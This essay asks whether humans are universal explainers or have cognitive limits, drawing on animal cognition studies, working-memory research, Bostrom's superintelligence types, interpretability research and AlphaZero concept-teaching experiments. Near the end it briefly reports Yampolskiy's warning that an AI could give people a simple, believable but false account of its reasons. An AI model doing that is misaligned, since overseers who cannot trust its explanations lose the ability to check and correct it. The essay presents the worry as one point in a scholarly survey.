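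The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed in 2022 that humans alone store what they see and hear as short mental programs. *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* describes the idea that people build these programs by joining or repeating a few basic elements, or by nesting one program inside another. Someone who hears high, high, low, low, high, high, low, low can remember "two high, two low, twice" instead of eight separate tones.

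Other researchers look for the difference in how people learn from one another. The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that young children have special social learning skills that let each generation build on the last. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich emphasizes the group more. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), he thinks human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations.

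### Toddlers and apes

Tomasello helped test the cultural theory in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007). The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Ten tasks involved objects, such as keeping track of hidden food. Six involved other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes by about the same margin on both kinds of task.

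| Correct answers (per cent) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All object tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |

The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the tasks with objects and about twice as well on the social tasks. The social average depends heavily on copying, which had only three trials but made up a third of that average. Without copying, the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

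Herrmann and colleagues offered another interpretation, that humans may be special in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the apes at working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, and at judging which tool would work before touching it. This interpretation would fit Deutsch's view, since explanations are often about things nobody can see.

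The tie between chimpanzees and children on object tasks is weaker evidence against general intelligence than it looks, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. Human adults are far better with objects than chimpanzees. The experiment doesn't show how much of that later advantage comes from culture and how much from further brain growth.

### Nested brackets and bonobo calls

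In *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) tested recursion without language. Participants learned to touch four pictures of brackets in the orders CAac and CBbc, where a capital letter stands for an opening bracket and the same small letter for its partner. In both orders, one pair sits inside the other.

Then they saw A, a, B and b together for the first time, and nobody corrected the order they chose. Someone who had noticed the nesting would choose ABba or BAab. Someone who had learned only that opening brackets come early and closing ones late would be just as likely to choose ABab, in which the pairs cross. Random guessing would produce a nested order about 8 per cent of the time.

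American adults nested the brackets in 93 per cent of trials. The figure was 63 per cent for adults of the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, 43 per cent for American children aged three to five, and 26 per cent for three macaque monkeys. The monkeys did better than chance, but they crossed the pairs 50 times and nested them 47 times, so they had probably learned only where opening and closing brackets go, not which ones match.

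After practising two more lists, the monkeys nested the pairs 49 times and crossed them 19 times. The researchers then used brackets the monkeys had never seen. One monkey, Beyoncé, still nested the pairs more often than crossing them, by 34 to 16, while the other two showed no clear preference.

One successful monkey refutes the claim that no other animal can do this, at least for a single level of nesting. But the monkeys needed well over a thousand trials to learn a typical list, while the children could move on after getting three out of five right. Children who remembered more digits tended to nest more often, though the link was modest. Their age made almost no difference. Memory may therefore explain part of the difference between the groups.

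Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, looked in wild apes for another ingredient of language, combining meaningful parts into a larger meaning. Zimmer (2025) reports that Berthet recorded 567 single calls and 425 pairs in the Democratic Republic of Congo and filled in a 336-item checklist on the circumstances of each call. The team then drew a kind of map that placed calls from similar situations close together, and compared the pairs with the single calls that made them up.

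Four kinds of bonobo call pairs had meanings related to both calls. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other, as "pumpkin" modifies "pie". Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* describes one pair, a peep that seems to mean roughly "I would like to" followed by a whistle that seems to mean "let's stay together". Nobody knows exactly what the pair means, but bonobos use it in tense social situations such as sex and displays of dominance.

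A specialist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain objected that the team had inferred all the meanings from the circumstances. The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips told Scientific American that even bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, might meet most of the criteria.

Even if the team is right, seven types of call allow at most 49 ordered pairs. Townsend says that the bonobo system is orders of magnitude simpler than human language. The result makes it more likely that our ancestors already had some of the ingredients of language, but it is compatible with a later jump, which may have come when an ancestor first built combinations out of other combinations.

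### Gradual growth with sudden effects

Two of the researchers on the bracket experiment doubt that any special ability set humans apart from apes. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, call such theories "silver bullets" and object that each leaves the other human talents unexplained. A gift for grammar, for example, wouldn't explain complex tools. They argue that human brains store more information and pass it faster between systems such as memory and attention.

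Humans do have an advantage in tasks that involve neither language nor other people. One such task is to pick the odd one out of three objects. To reach 90 per cent accuracy, monkeys took 3,508 trials, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five about 203, and six-year-olds 96. Cantlon and Piantadosi would explain the apes' poor copying in the same way. Learning from someone else is harder than learning alone because the learner has to keep up with the teacher.

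They also explain how a gradual increase in memory could have a sudden effect. A learner must hold four items in mind to notice that AB repeats in ABAB. In their computer model, learners that could hold fewer than four or five items could discover hardly any patterns, even though they had all the operations needed to describe them. An ape might similarly have something like Dehaene's mental programs but too little memory to use them.

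The theory of computation offers a parallel. Suppose a machine can reread an input of n symbols any number of times but has little working memory. If that memory grows more slowly than log(log n), the machine can do no more than a finite automaton, which cannot match a's with b's in strings of every length. The threshold is very low, since the base-2 value of log(log n) is only about five for a billion symbols.

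Above this threshold, machines with limited memory have no highest level. If their memory can grow sufficiently faster with the length of the input, they can solve problems they couldn't solve before. All of these machines are still below Aaronson's ceiling. The mathematics therefore allows both a threshold near the bottom and endless further gains for any mind whose memory is limited.

One of Cantlon and Piantadosi's own examples is awkward for their theory. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember where five numerals had flashed on a screen about as well as humans could. Remembering five items should be enough to spot the pattern in ABAB, so limited memory can't be the whole reason chimpanzees don't learn grammar. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that capacity also includes moving information around the brain. But they admit that capacity is hard to measure directly, which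 makes the theory hard to refute.

If they are right, nothing suggests that the gains stop at human brain size. They write that some rules and patterns are already too long or complex for humans to understand. Deutsch would answer that people can write long patterns down, so this limit matters only if writing is a poor substitute for a larger memory.

Today's gap between humans and apes is also weak evidence of a single step. Another reply to *Darwin's mistake*, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent gap to the extinction of all our closest relatives. Neanderthals and several other kinds of human were still alive tens of thousands of years ago. If they and their predecessors had all survived, we might see a gradual progression from apes to humans.

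### Patel's cat

If the ability to explain came gradually, some animals should have a little of it. In the interview with Deutsch, Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto a door handle to open the door, without having seen anyone do this. The cat seems to guess how the door works and then test the guess. Patel suggested that if a cat can have bounded creativity, human creativity might be bounded too.

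Deutsch credited the cat's genes, since a program for jumping onto branches might also work on door handles. Similarly, a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest dodges trees in a pattern it has never seen before, because its genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning what it sees into suitable movements. Another wolf would do the same in its position. Telling a scary story about a wolf, as people do, needs much less sophisticated programming, but no animal can do it.

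Patel replied that he could hardly imagine how the ancestors of cats would have acquired genetic knowledge about metal rods that open wooden planks.

Deutsch is right that flexible behaviour doesn't have to involve explanations. But his answer extends too easily to anything an animal does, given a sufficiently general inborn program. Beyoncé is a harder case than the cat, since monkeys in the wild never need to nest brackets. Deutsch could say that she was born with a general program for learning sequences. But if an inborn program can pick up an abstract rule and apply it to new symbols, human creativity might be a more general program of the same sort, with its own limits. The campfire story shows that humans have something cats lack, as Patel agreed, but it doesn't show that this is unlimited.

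### From one threshold to no more

Even if there was a single threshold, that wouldn't show it was the last one. Complex cells, the kind that make up plants and animals, crossed a real threshold when they became able to use far more energy than bacteria, yet nervous systems and language came later. The threshold version is true only if our ancestors jumped to the top, and showing that they made a big jump doesn't establish that.

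Some people who disagree with Egan think it would be a remarkable coincidence if the least intelligence needed for civilisation were also the most that any mind could have. Hominids gradually became cleverer until they could farm and build cities, and they then did so within a short time by evolutionary standards, without first evolving better brains. We should therefore expect humans to have roughly the least intelligence needed for civilisation.

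Universalists can reply that it is no coincidence that humans have reached the ceiling. If the ability to create explanations is all or nothing, the first species to have any of it has all of it. That species need not have needed the full ability, just as the first person to devise a way of writing numbers without an upper limit may only have wanted to count sheep.

This reply shows that the coincidence argument works only against someone who already thinks of intelligence as a long ladder, but it provides no evidence for the ceiling. Someone who starts out unsure should probably still count the coincidence argument slightly against the threshold version, since many possible ladders extend above us and only a special kind ends exactly at our level.

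The reply also doesn't address how competent humans are. Even if humans have the greatest possible range, there was no selection pressure to make us quicker or more skilful than our ancestors needed to be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we are probably the stupidest biological species capable of starting a technological civilisation. A universalist can accept this and hold that we are universal explainers, but close to the worst ones possible.

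### If culture was the threshold

A cultural threshold would raise different questions, because culture is partly outside the brain. *Human evolution and AI evolution (with Dwarkesh Patel)* (Greenberg, 2024) discusses a group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people who lived 50,000 to 60,000 years ago and were ancestors of everyone with Eurasian ancestry. Patel said the geneticist David Reich suspects they found some cultural way to keep knowledge that other groups lost when their elders died. Patel wasn't satisfied with this explanation, because language is much older than the group, and he said he didn't know what had happened.

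If Reich is right, one group of humans gained an enormous advantage over others without any large change in their brains. Something similar could happen again between minds with the same range.

Patel also described a more reassuring argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. Early humans had capable brains but kept losing what they learned, so they advanced rapidly once they began to keep it. AI developers can already train each new model on all the old data and add more, so AI doesn't have this weakness to overcome. This is a good reason not to expect exactly the same leap, but human culture has other weaknesses that AI could avoid.

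One of them is how slowly people learn from each other. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that a person's knowledge of language takes up about 12.5 million bits, which people spend their whole childhood acquiring. One computer can send that much, about 1.5 megabytes, to another in less than a second. An AI model is far larger, but copying one still takes much less time than raising a child.

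Patel pointed out that a company could copy an AI worker along with everything it had learned on the job, including know-how nobody had written down. He also imagined merging the copies into one mind that would know what all of them had learned. Merging is more speculative than copying, which is routine for software. Either would create only a quantitative gap, but if culture raised humans above apes, a better way of sharing knowledge might raise AI just as far above humans.

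Universalists' best answer is that apes can't join human culture even when people try to teach them. In a study that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, a bonobo and a child received similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from about two meaningful units to about three, while the bonobo's stayed at about one. It isn't obvious that humans would be in the bonobo's position with an AI civilisation, because they could study whatever it wrote in a language they knew, though it might write much faster than they could read.

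The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has said things that seem to support both sides. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), he described a threshold of "representational universality", modelled on the universality of computers. A mind crosses it when its stock of concepts becomes "extensible without any obvious limit", and he thought our species did so as it evolved from earlier primates. But in a 2023 podcast interview, he said AI might become "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches", a thought he called terrifying.

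Hofstadter had clearly given up his belief that machines with human-level intelligence were a very long way off, but it is less clear that he had given up his belief in a threshold. He stressed how fast AI was improving, and that the systems had vastly more knowledge than he did and worked vastly faster. Two minds on the same side of a threshold can differ in all those ways. These reasons don't fully support the comparison with cockroaches, because a cockroach wouldn't understand us however slowly we explained ourselves.

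## Mental capacities that humans might lack

A mind as far above ours as ours is above a cockroach's would presumably need something besides more speed and knowledge. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom tries to describe what that is by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", surpassing us by at least as much as we surpass elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

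### The argument from missing modules

Bostrom concludes that specific features of the human brain explain much of our lead over other animals. He doesn't think raw computing power explains it, because the brains of elephants and whales probably have more. He doesn't think teamwork fully explains it either, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many abilities that intensively trained chimpanzees lack. (Even these bands, though, inherit their language and skills from countless earlier people.)

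Bostrom finds further support in people who lack a single ability. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune, though most of their other abilities are normal. They don't lack general intelligence, so recognising tunes must also take specialised circuits. He infers that there could be useful talents that no human has, because no human has the circuits for them. A mind with such talents might need no more computing power than a human brain. If we gained a talent as valuable as language, he writes, we would become superintelligent.

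Some talents are beyond any human, such as catching insects in the dark by listening for echoes, as bats do. But amusia is a poor model of a limit on understanding, because a physicist with amusia could learn what a melody is, measure the pitch of each note and establish that two recordings contain the same tune. The physicist would lack only the ability to recognize the tune instantly by ear, and perhaps the experience of hearing music. Language is a better example for Bostrom, because a creature without it misses nearly everything that humans understand. Universalists can reply that language, or whatever made it possible, gave humans an unlimited range of understanding, so nothing comparable is left to gain.

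Bostrom claims that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that are "for all practical purposes" beyond the direct reach of the other two kinds, much as an office building full of hack writers couldn't replace Proust. This is a weaker claim than denying universality. He also distinguishes direct reach from *indirect reach*, which includes whatever a mind could do after first building a better mind. If humans can eventually build a superintelligence, they have the same indirect reach as that superintelligence.

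Humans lack nothing by that measure, but it makes the question pointless. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, instead requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 so that they can't match a superintelligence by building one first.

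A fair test of any proposed capacity needs a similar restriction. It should compare the capacity with what an ordinary person without implants could do given unlimited time, unlimited paper and a patient teacher. If the person could get the same results by working longer and taking more notes, the capacity amounts to extra speed and memory. If the person would need a new way of thinking but could learn it, the capacity is a better program. A capacity would be outside human range, and refute conclusion A, only if the person could never understand its results, however long the lessons.

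### Many variables at once

People can keep only a few items in mind at a time, which is a handicap when everything in a problem depends on everything else. If 50 factors influence an economy and any of them can change the effect of any other, there are 1,225 pairs to consider and 19,600 groups of three. A person can write them all down but can think about only a few together. Bostrom suggests that a machine with a larger working memory might grasp such relationships intuitively, where humans must rely on "plodding calculation".

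Language models come closest to this among existing systems. They relate each word of their input to the words before it, and Genewein and colleagues note that current models can take in several books within seconds. No human can take in text that fast, though a model that takes in a book may not grasp how all its parts fit together.

By the definition of range, this capacity is just more memory. It may also be a difference in understanding, depending on what understanding means. If understanding the economy means being able to answer any question about it correctly, a person with enough paper and time could understand it. If it means seeing how all 50 factors work together, someone who has checked every pair of factors may still not understand, like a student who has verified each line of a proof without seeing why it works. People usually solve this problem by finding a simpler description,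 but some truths may have no description simple enough for a human to take in at once.

Bostrom speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because human brains are unsuited to it, and he compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Progress may also be slow for other reasons, such as questions that are badly posed or have no answer.

### A sense for code

Seeing a room feels effortless, though the brain does an enormous amount of computation to turn the light on two retinas into a scene with objects. Textbook geometry feels hard because we have no special circuits for it. In a note to his book, Bostrom compares explicit logical reasoning to a slow, cumbersome simulation of a computer, run on a brain built for other things.

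Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the design and dangers of advanced AI, proposed giving an AI circuits of this kind for computer code. In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) said he intended an exact comparison with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. The visual cortex detects simple features, such as edges, and builds them up into more complex ones. A codic cortex would likewise detect simple features of a program, then larger patterns, before any deliberate thought began. It wouldn't design programs, just as the visual cortex doesn't design the objects we see. *Sensory modality for code* uses the example of robot football, where software has to turn the raw signal from an overhead camera into the positions of the ball and the players.

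A mind with this sense might notice a bug as quickly as we notice that a chair is missing a leg. AI models can already do remarkable work on code. Genewein and colleagues mention one project that moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another in which AI found, checked and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. These results don't show whether the models perceive code in the way Yudkowsky describes or work through it very fast.

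With practice, humans can acquire something like a new sensory modality. In his post, Yudkowsky asks whether the chess champion Garry Kasparov had one for chess, and strong players do seem to see threats without looking for them. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, cites evidence that the brain region for recognising faces also helps people become experts at other fine visual distinctions. If so, brains can reuse old circuits for new tasks, though these probably work less well than circuits an engineer could make for the purpose.

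A codic sense would reveal only facts about code that humans can understand, such as that a program crashes when a list is empty. A programmer might need a week to find that fact but could confirm it in a minute once somebody pointed it out. Universalists can therefore accommodate this capacity more easily than any of the others proposed.

### Editing, copying and merging minds

Yudkowsky remarks that a person can remember a birthday party but can't remember the brain storing the memory. We perceive only the top level of our own minds, and we often get even that wrong. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) points out that most people can't say how they recognise a face. He also cites experiments in which people with surgically separated brain hemispheres made up reasons for what they had just done.

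An AI could have a complete record of its own workings. It could copy itself, change one part of the copy, give the copy some hard problems and keep the change if the copy did better. It would be applying conjecture and criticism to the way it thinks. A person would find it much harder to test extra neurons in one area of the cortex, and couldn't easily remove them.

But people can have a complete record of something without understanding it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this as the strange feature of research on neural networks. Researchers know every number inside a network, can change any of them and can repeat an experiment exactly, yet they typically don't know how the network does what it does. Models also seem to have little ability to report what happens inside them. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic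 planted the internal pattern for a particular concept in Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best of them detected and named it about a fifth of the time.

Humans and AIs may also share a limit. Yampolskiy quotes a theorem by Arthur Charlesworth which, according to Charlesworth, shows that no agent, natural or artificial, can fully understand itself in a certain strict, deductive sense.

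A mind that can edit itself differs from a human mind mostly in having easier access to its own workings. Neuroscientists could in principle study and alter a brain in the same way, only far more slowly and dangerously. A mind might edit itself into a program that humans couldn't understand, but then the barrier would be the new program rather than the ability to edit, and whether such a program is possible would still be an open question.

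Bostrom describes a version of Patel's idea of merging AI copies, in which a billion copies synchronise their memories every hour. Engineers do something like this when they train a large model. Many copies work on different data, and each calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers. If one copy calculates that a certain number should rise by 0.4 and another that it should fall by 0.1, both raise it by the average, 0.15. Genewein and colleagues list this sharing of averaged adjustments among the advantages that grow with computing power. This method requires copies that are nearly alike, and Bostrom notes that arbitrary pairs of AIs couldn't simply swap memories.

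Merging minds would by itself create only a quantitative gap, but Bostrom says that a collective might become so well integrated that it turned into a single mind with a higher quality of intelligence. A universalist would have to answer that this mind still understands nothing its members couldn't have learned one after another. That seems right if each step of its thinking makes sense to some member, but it is less obvious if the important ideas exist only in the whole, just as a person can understand arithmetic though none of their neurons does.

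### Thinking in vectors

A language model works on *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers, between one word and the next. When it reasons in writing, it has to choose one word at each step, and much of the information in the vector is lost. In late 2024 Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small model to feed the vector back into itself instead. On logic puzzles that required a lot of searching, it did better than a model that reasoned in words, but it did worse on school maths problems.

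Zhu and colleagues (2025) offered a mathematical explanation of the gain. Suppose the task is to tell whether one town can be reached from another on a network of one-way roads. A written chain of reasoning tends to follow one route at a time, but a vector can represent a blend of all the towns reachable in one step, then in two, and so on. If the shortest route between any two connected towns is at most ten steps, about ten rounds are enough, even with thousands of towns. For models that reason in writing, the best known guarantee was that they could solve the problem in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of towns.

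A person with paper can use the same method by listing all the towns within one step, then those within two. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search and teach it to beginners. So in this example, thinking in vectors is a faster way to run a program that humans already have.

The harder question is whether vectors could encode an idea that no words, diagrams or examples could convey to a person. Chess is one way to investigate this. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and its knowledge is stored entirely as numbers.

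### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge is familiar to humans. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its internal numbers after training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the knowledge that humans lacked.

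They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart in strength, preferred different moves. When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it liked best with lines it had rejected, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step. They then looked for a vector v that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ holds the internal numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ those for a rejected one. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A vector that passes measures something that is more present in the good plan than in the bad one. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the sign.) They preferred vectors with few entries other than zero, because they wanted a concept to be a single unit of knowledge.

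This produced many vectors, most of them useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then tested whether each concept was new by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

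The students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
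| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from choosing AlphaZero's move 25 per cent of the time to choosing it 47 per cent of the time. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the cover around Black's king, then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness let White give up the queen a few moves later for a lasting advantage. The grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "something new" and "not natural". On the concept behind this puzzle, one grandmaster improved from zero correct answers out of four to two out of four.

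The result is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman program has discovered, and from only a handful of examples. It is weaker evidence about how much the lessons helped, because no comparison group studied other puzzles and the new puzzles may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, though players this good look for strange moves anyway.

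The experiment can't show that all of AlphaZero's ideas are teachable, because the filters removed any concept that a weaker version of AlphaZero failed to learn. Many of the discarded vectors were probably familiar ideas or noise, so their number doesn't measure how many ideas were beyond people. We also can't be certain that the grandmasters learned the same concept AlphaZero has. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what the example positions for a concept have in common.

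Chess is also an easy test for universalists, because its rules fit on a page and a beginner could replay the moves of any plan. An AI that worked on physics might use concepts for things that humans had never described. The fall in scores on two of the concepts is hardly evidence of a limit, though, since the grandmasters had seen only four worked examples of each.

### Alien concepts

Researchers in *interpretability*, who try to work out how neural networks reach their results, have reason to hope that AlphaZero is typical. Some concepts that a machine understands and humans don't might become clear to us with effort and a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if it is effectively impossible to translate into human terms. They conjecture that AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that matter for what the systems do.

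They call the general form of this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and compare it to Deutsch's idea of universal explainers. The strong version holds that humans can understand *everything* important in the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak version holds that they can understand *most* of what is important. Both allow humans plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools.

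Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak version of the principle is true. That is a reason to want it to be true and to find out whether it is, but they offer no arguments for the principle itself. They also leave the complexity class undefined. The principle would be true by definition if the class contained only minds whose explanations humans could follow, while the strong version would be close to conclusion A if the class contained every possible mind. "Effectively" is also unclear, since a translation that took a million years would be effectively impossible but wouldn't threaten universality.

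Yampolskiy, by contrast, holds that advanced AI will make some decisions that no human could fully understand. He gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that cites only the two most important facts leaves out the other 98, which also affected the result. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is accurate but useless. The problem would be far larger for an AI that weighed billions of factors.

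He supports this with a counting argument. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Some decisions may therefore have no accurate account shorter than the whole computation. But no AI could shorten those strings either, so this limit doesn't show that an AI could explain things we can't. An explanation can also leave out detail without being wrong. For example, physicists can explain why a heated gas pushes harder on its container without tracking each molecule.

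Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has finitely many possible states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This leaves out the information people can store on paper. It also equates understanding something with having room for a complete copy of it, which would mean that nobody understands the sun.

Yampolskiy's claim that some concepts are out of reach because they would take an IQ above 250 is weaker still. IQ scores rank people against one another, and on the usual scale we would expect fewer than one person in a hundred billion trillion to score above 250. We therefore can't infer which ideas people can grasp from the fact that nobody has scored that high. He is more persuasive when he warns that an AI could give us a simple, believable and false account of its reasons. To check whether they had understood an AI's idea, people would have to use it on new cases, as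 the grandmasters did.

Genewein and colleagues raise nearly the opposite worry. Because today's models learn mostly from human writing, they may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts, and their superiority may come only from speed and memory. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the *abstraction barrier*. They suggest that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real, language models have no concepts alien to humans because they have hardly any concepts of their own.

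AlphaZero got past any such barrier in chess, where it could test its ideas in as many games as it liked. An AI that wanted new concepts in physics or biology would have to test many of them in physical experiments, and Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions and biological processes take time, however fast the AI thinks. Human scientists might therefore have longer to learn each new idea than the AI's thinking speed would suggest.

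## How far writing, notation and computers lift human limits

However long scientists studied an AI's ideas, their brains could hold only a little at once. Premise 4 is that humans can add whatever speed and memory they lack. People have added memory for thousands of years by writing things down. Whether writing makes up for a small working memory depends on what working memory does.

### Four things at a time

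*Working memory* is the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that it holds about seven items, though he meant this as a rough estimate. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that the real limit is three to five *chunks*. A chunk is a group of items that a person can treat as one because the group means something to them. Twelve random digits are too many for most people, but *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123. Someone who recognises 911 as the American emergency number and 007 as James Bond can remember those six digits as two chunks, and can remember all twelve as four chunks if the other two groups are also familiar.

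Chunks can also contain other chunks. Linhares, Chada and Aranha (2011), in *The Emergence of Miller's Magic Number on a Sparse Distributed Memory*, describe how strokes make up letters, letters words, and so on up to paragraphs. If every chunk had only four parts, ten layers of chunks would cover 4^10 basic pieces, or about a million. A person who can think about only four things at once can therefore learn to think about something enormous, if it divides into pieces that each have few parts. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a small working memory limits what humans could ever understand.

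Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit on working memory. People can repeat about eight digits but can keep only one or two pictures of shaded cubes in mind. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies to the connections between items rather than the items themselves. He gave people lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. They made more mistakes when the list was longer, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged. Such a limit would make complicated explanations hard to understand, because an explanation consists largely of connections.

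In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues tested how many connected variables people can consider together. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic, such as cakes, and participants had to complete a description to match the graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all used to reading this kind of data.

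Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. In a two-way interaction, the strength of that preference depends on a second variable, so that it is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. In a three-way interaction, a third variable, such as icing, changes how much stronger it is. Every variable had two values, so a full graph needed eight bars for three variables, 16 for four and 32 for five. The researchers tried to keep the amount of reading equal, for example by comparing one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that together had the same number of bars.

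*How much information is too much information?* (University of Queensland, 2005) found that participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. One participant said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

The participants had the graphs in front of them, so they didn't need to remember the data, but they still had to relate the bars to one another in their heads, and they failed at this. A person can calculate the pattern instead of trying to see it all at once. They can sort the 32 bars into pairs and subtract one bar in each pair from the other, which leaves 16 differences. They then subtract those in pairs to get eight, and continue until one number is left. This takes 31 subtractions, and they never have to think about more than two numbers at a time.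 The final number gives them the size and direction of the five-way interaction, though they may still not understand what it means for the cakes.

Halford drew a bolder conclusion than his experiment supports. He told the university that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". Mathematicians routinely reason about five-dimensional spaces they can't picture. He was more convincing about people who work under time pressure, such as those who coordinate firefighters. When they face too many variables, they may simplify the problem by leaving something out, and then make the wrong decision.

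### Numerals, notebooks and Einstein's pencil

A good notation can break a problem too big for working memory into steps that fit. In Roman numerals, 378 × 268 is CCCLXXVIII × CCLXVIII, and the obvious method is to multiply each letter of the first number by each letter of the second. That takes 80 small multiplications, starting with C × C, which makes ten Ms. The person calculating then has to collect the results and exchange every five Is for a V, every two Vs for an X, and so on. Without extra symbols for large numbers, the answer is a row of 101 Ms followed by CCCIV.

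In our numerals, the same sum needs nine small multiplications, arranged in three rows:

378 × 8 = 3,024

378 × 60 = 22,680

378 × 200 = 75,600

The rows add up to 101,304. At each step a person thinks about at most three items, two digits and perhaps a number to carry, which is within Cowan's limit. The position of a digit on the page records whether it stands for tens or hundreds. A patient Roman could have got the same answer, so the new numerals didn't extend the range of what people could calculate, but they made ordinary people much better at arithmetic without any change to their brains.

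In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) give long multiplication on paper and the computer game Tetris as examples of thinking that takes place partly outside the head. Tetris players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players therefore rotate shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit, as well as to put them in place. Clark and Chalmers hold that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens on a screen or a page.

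Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he reads in it without hesitation, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

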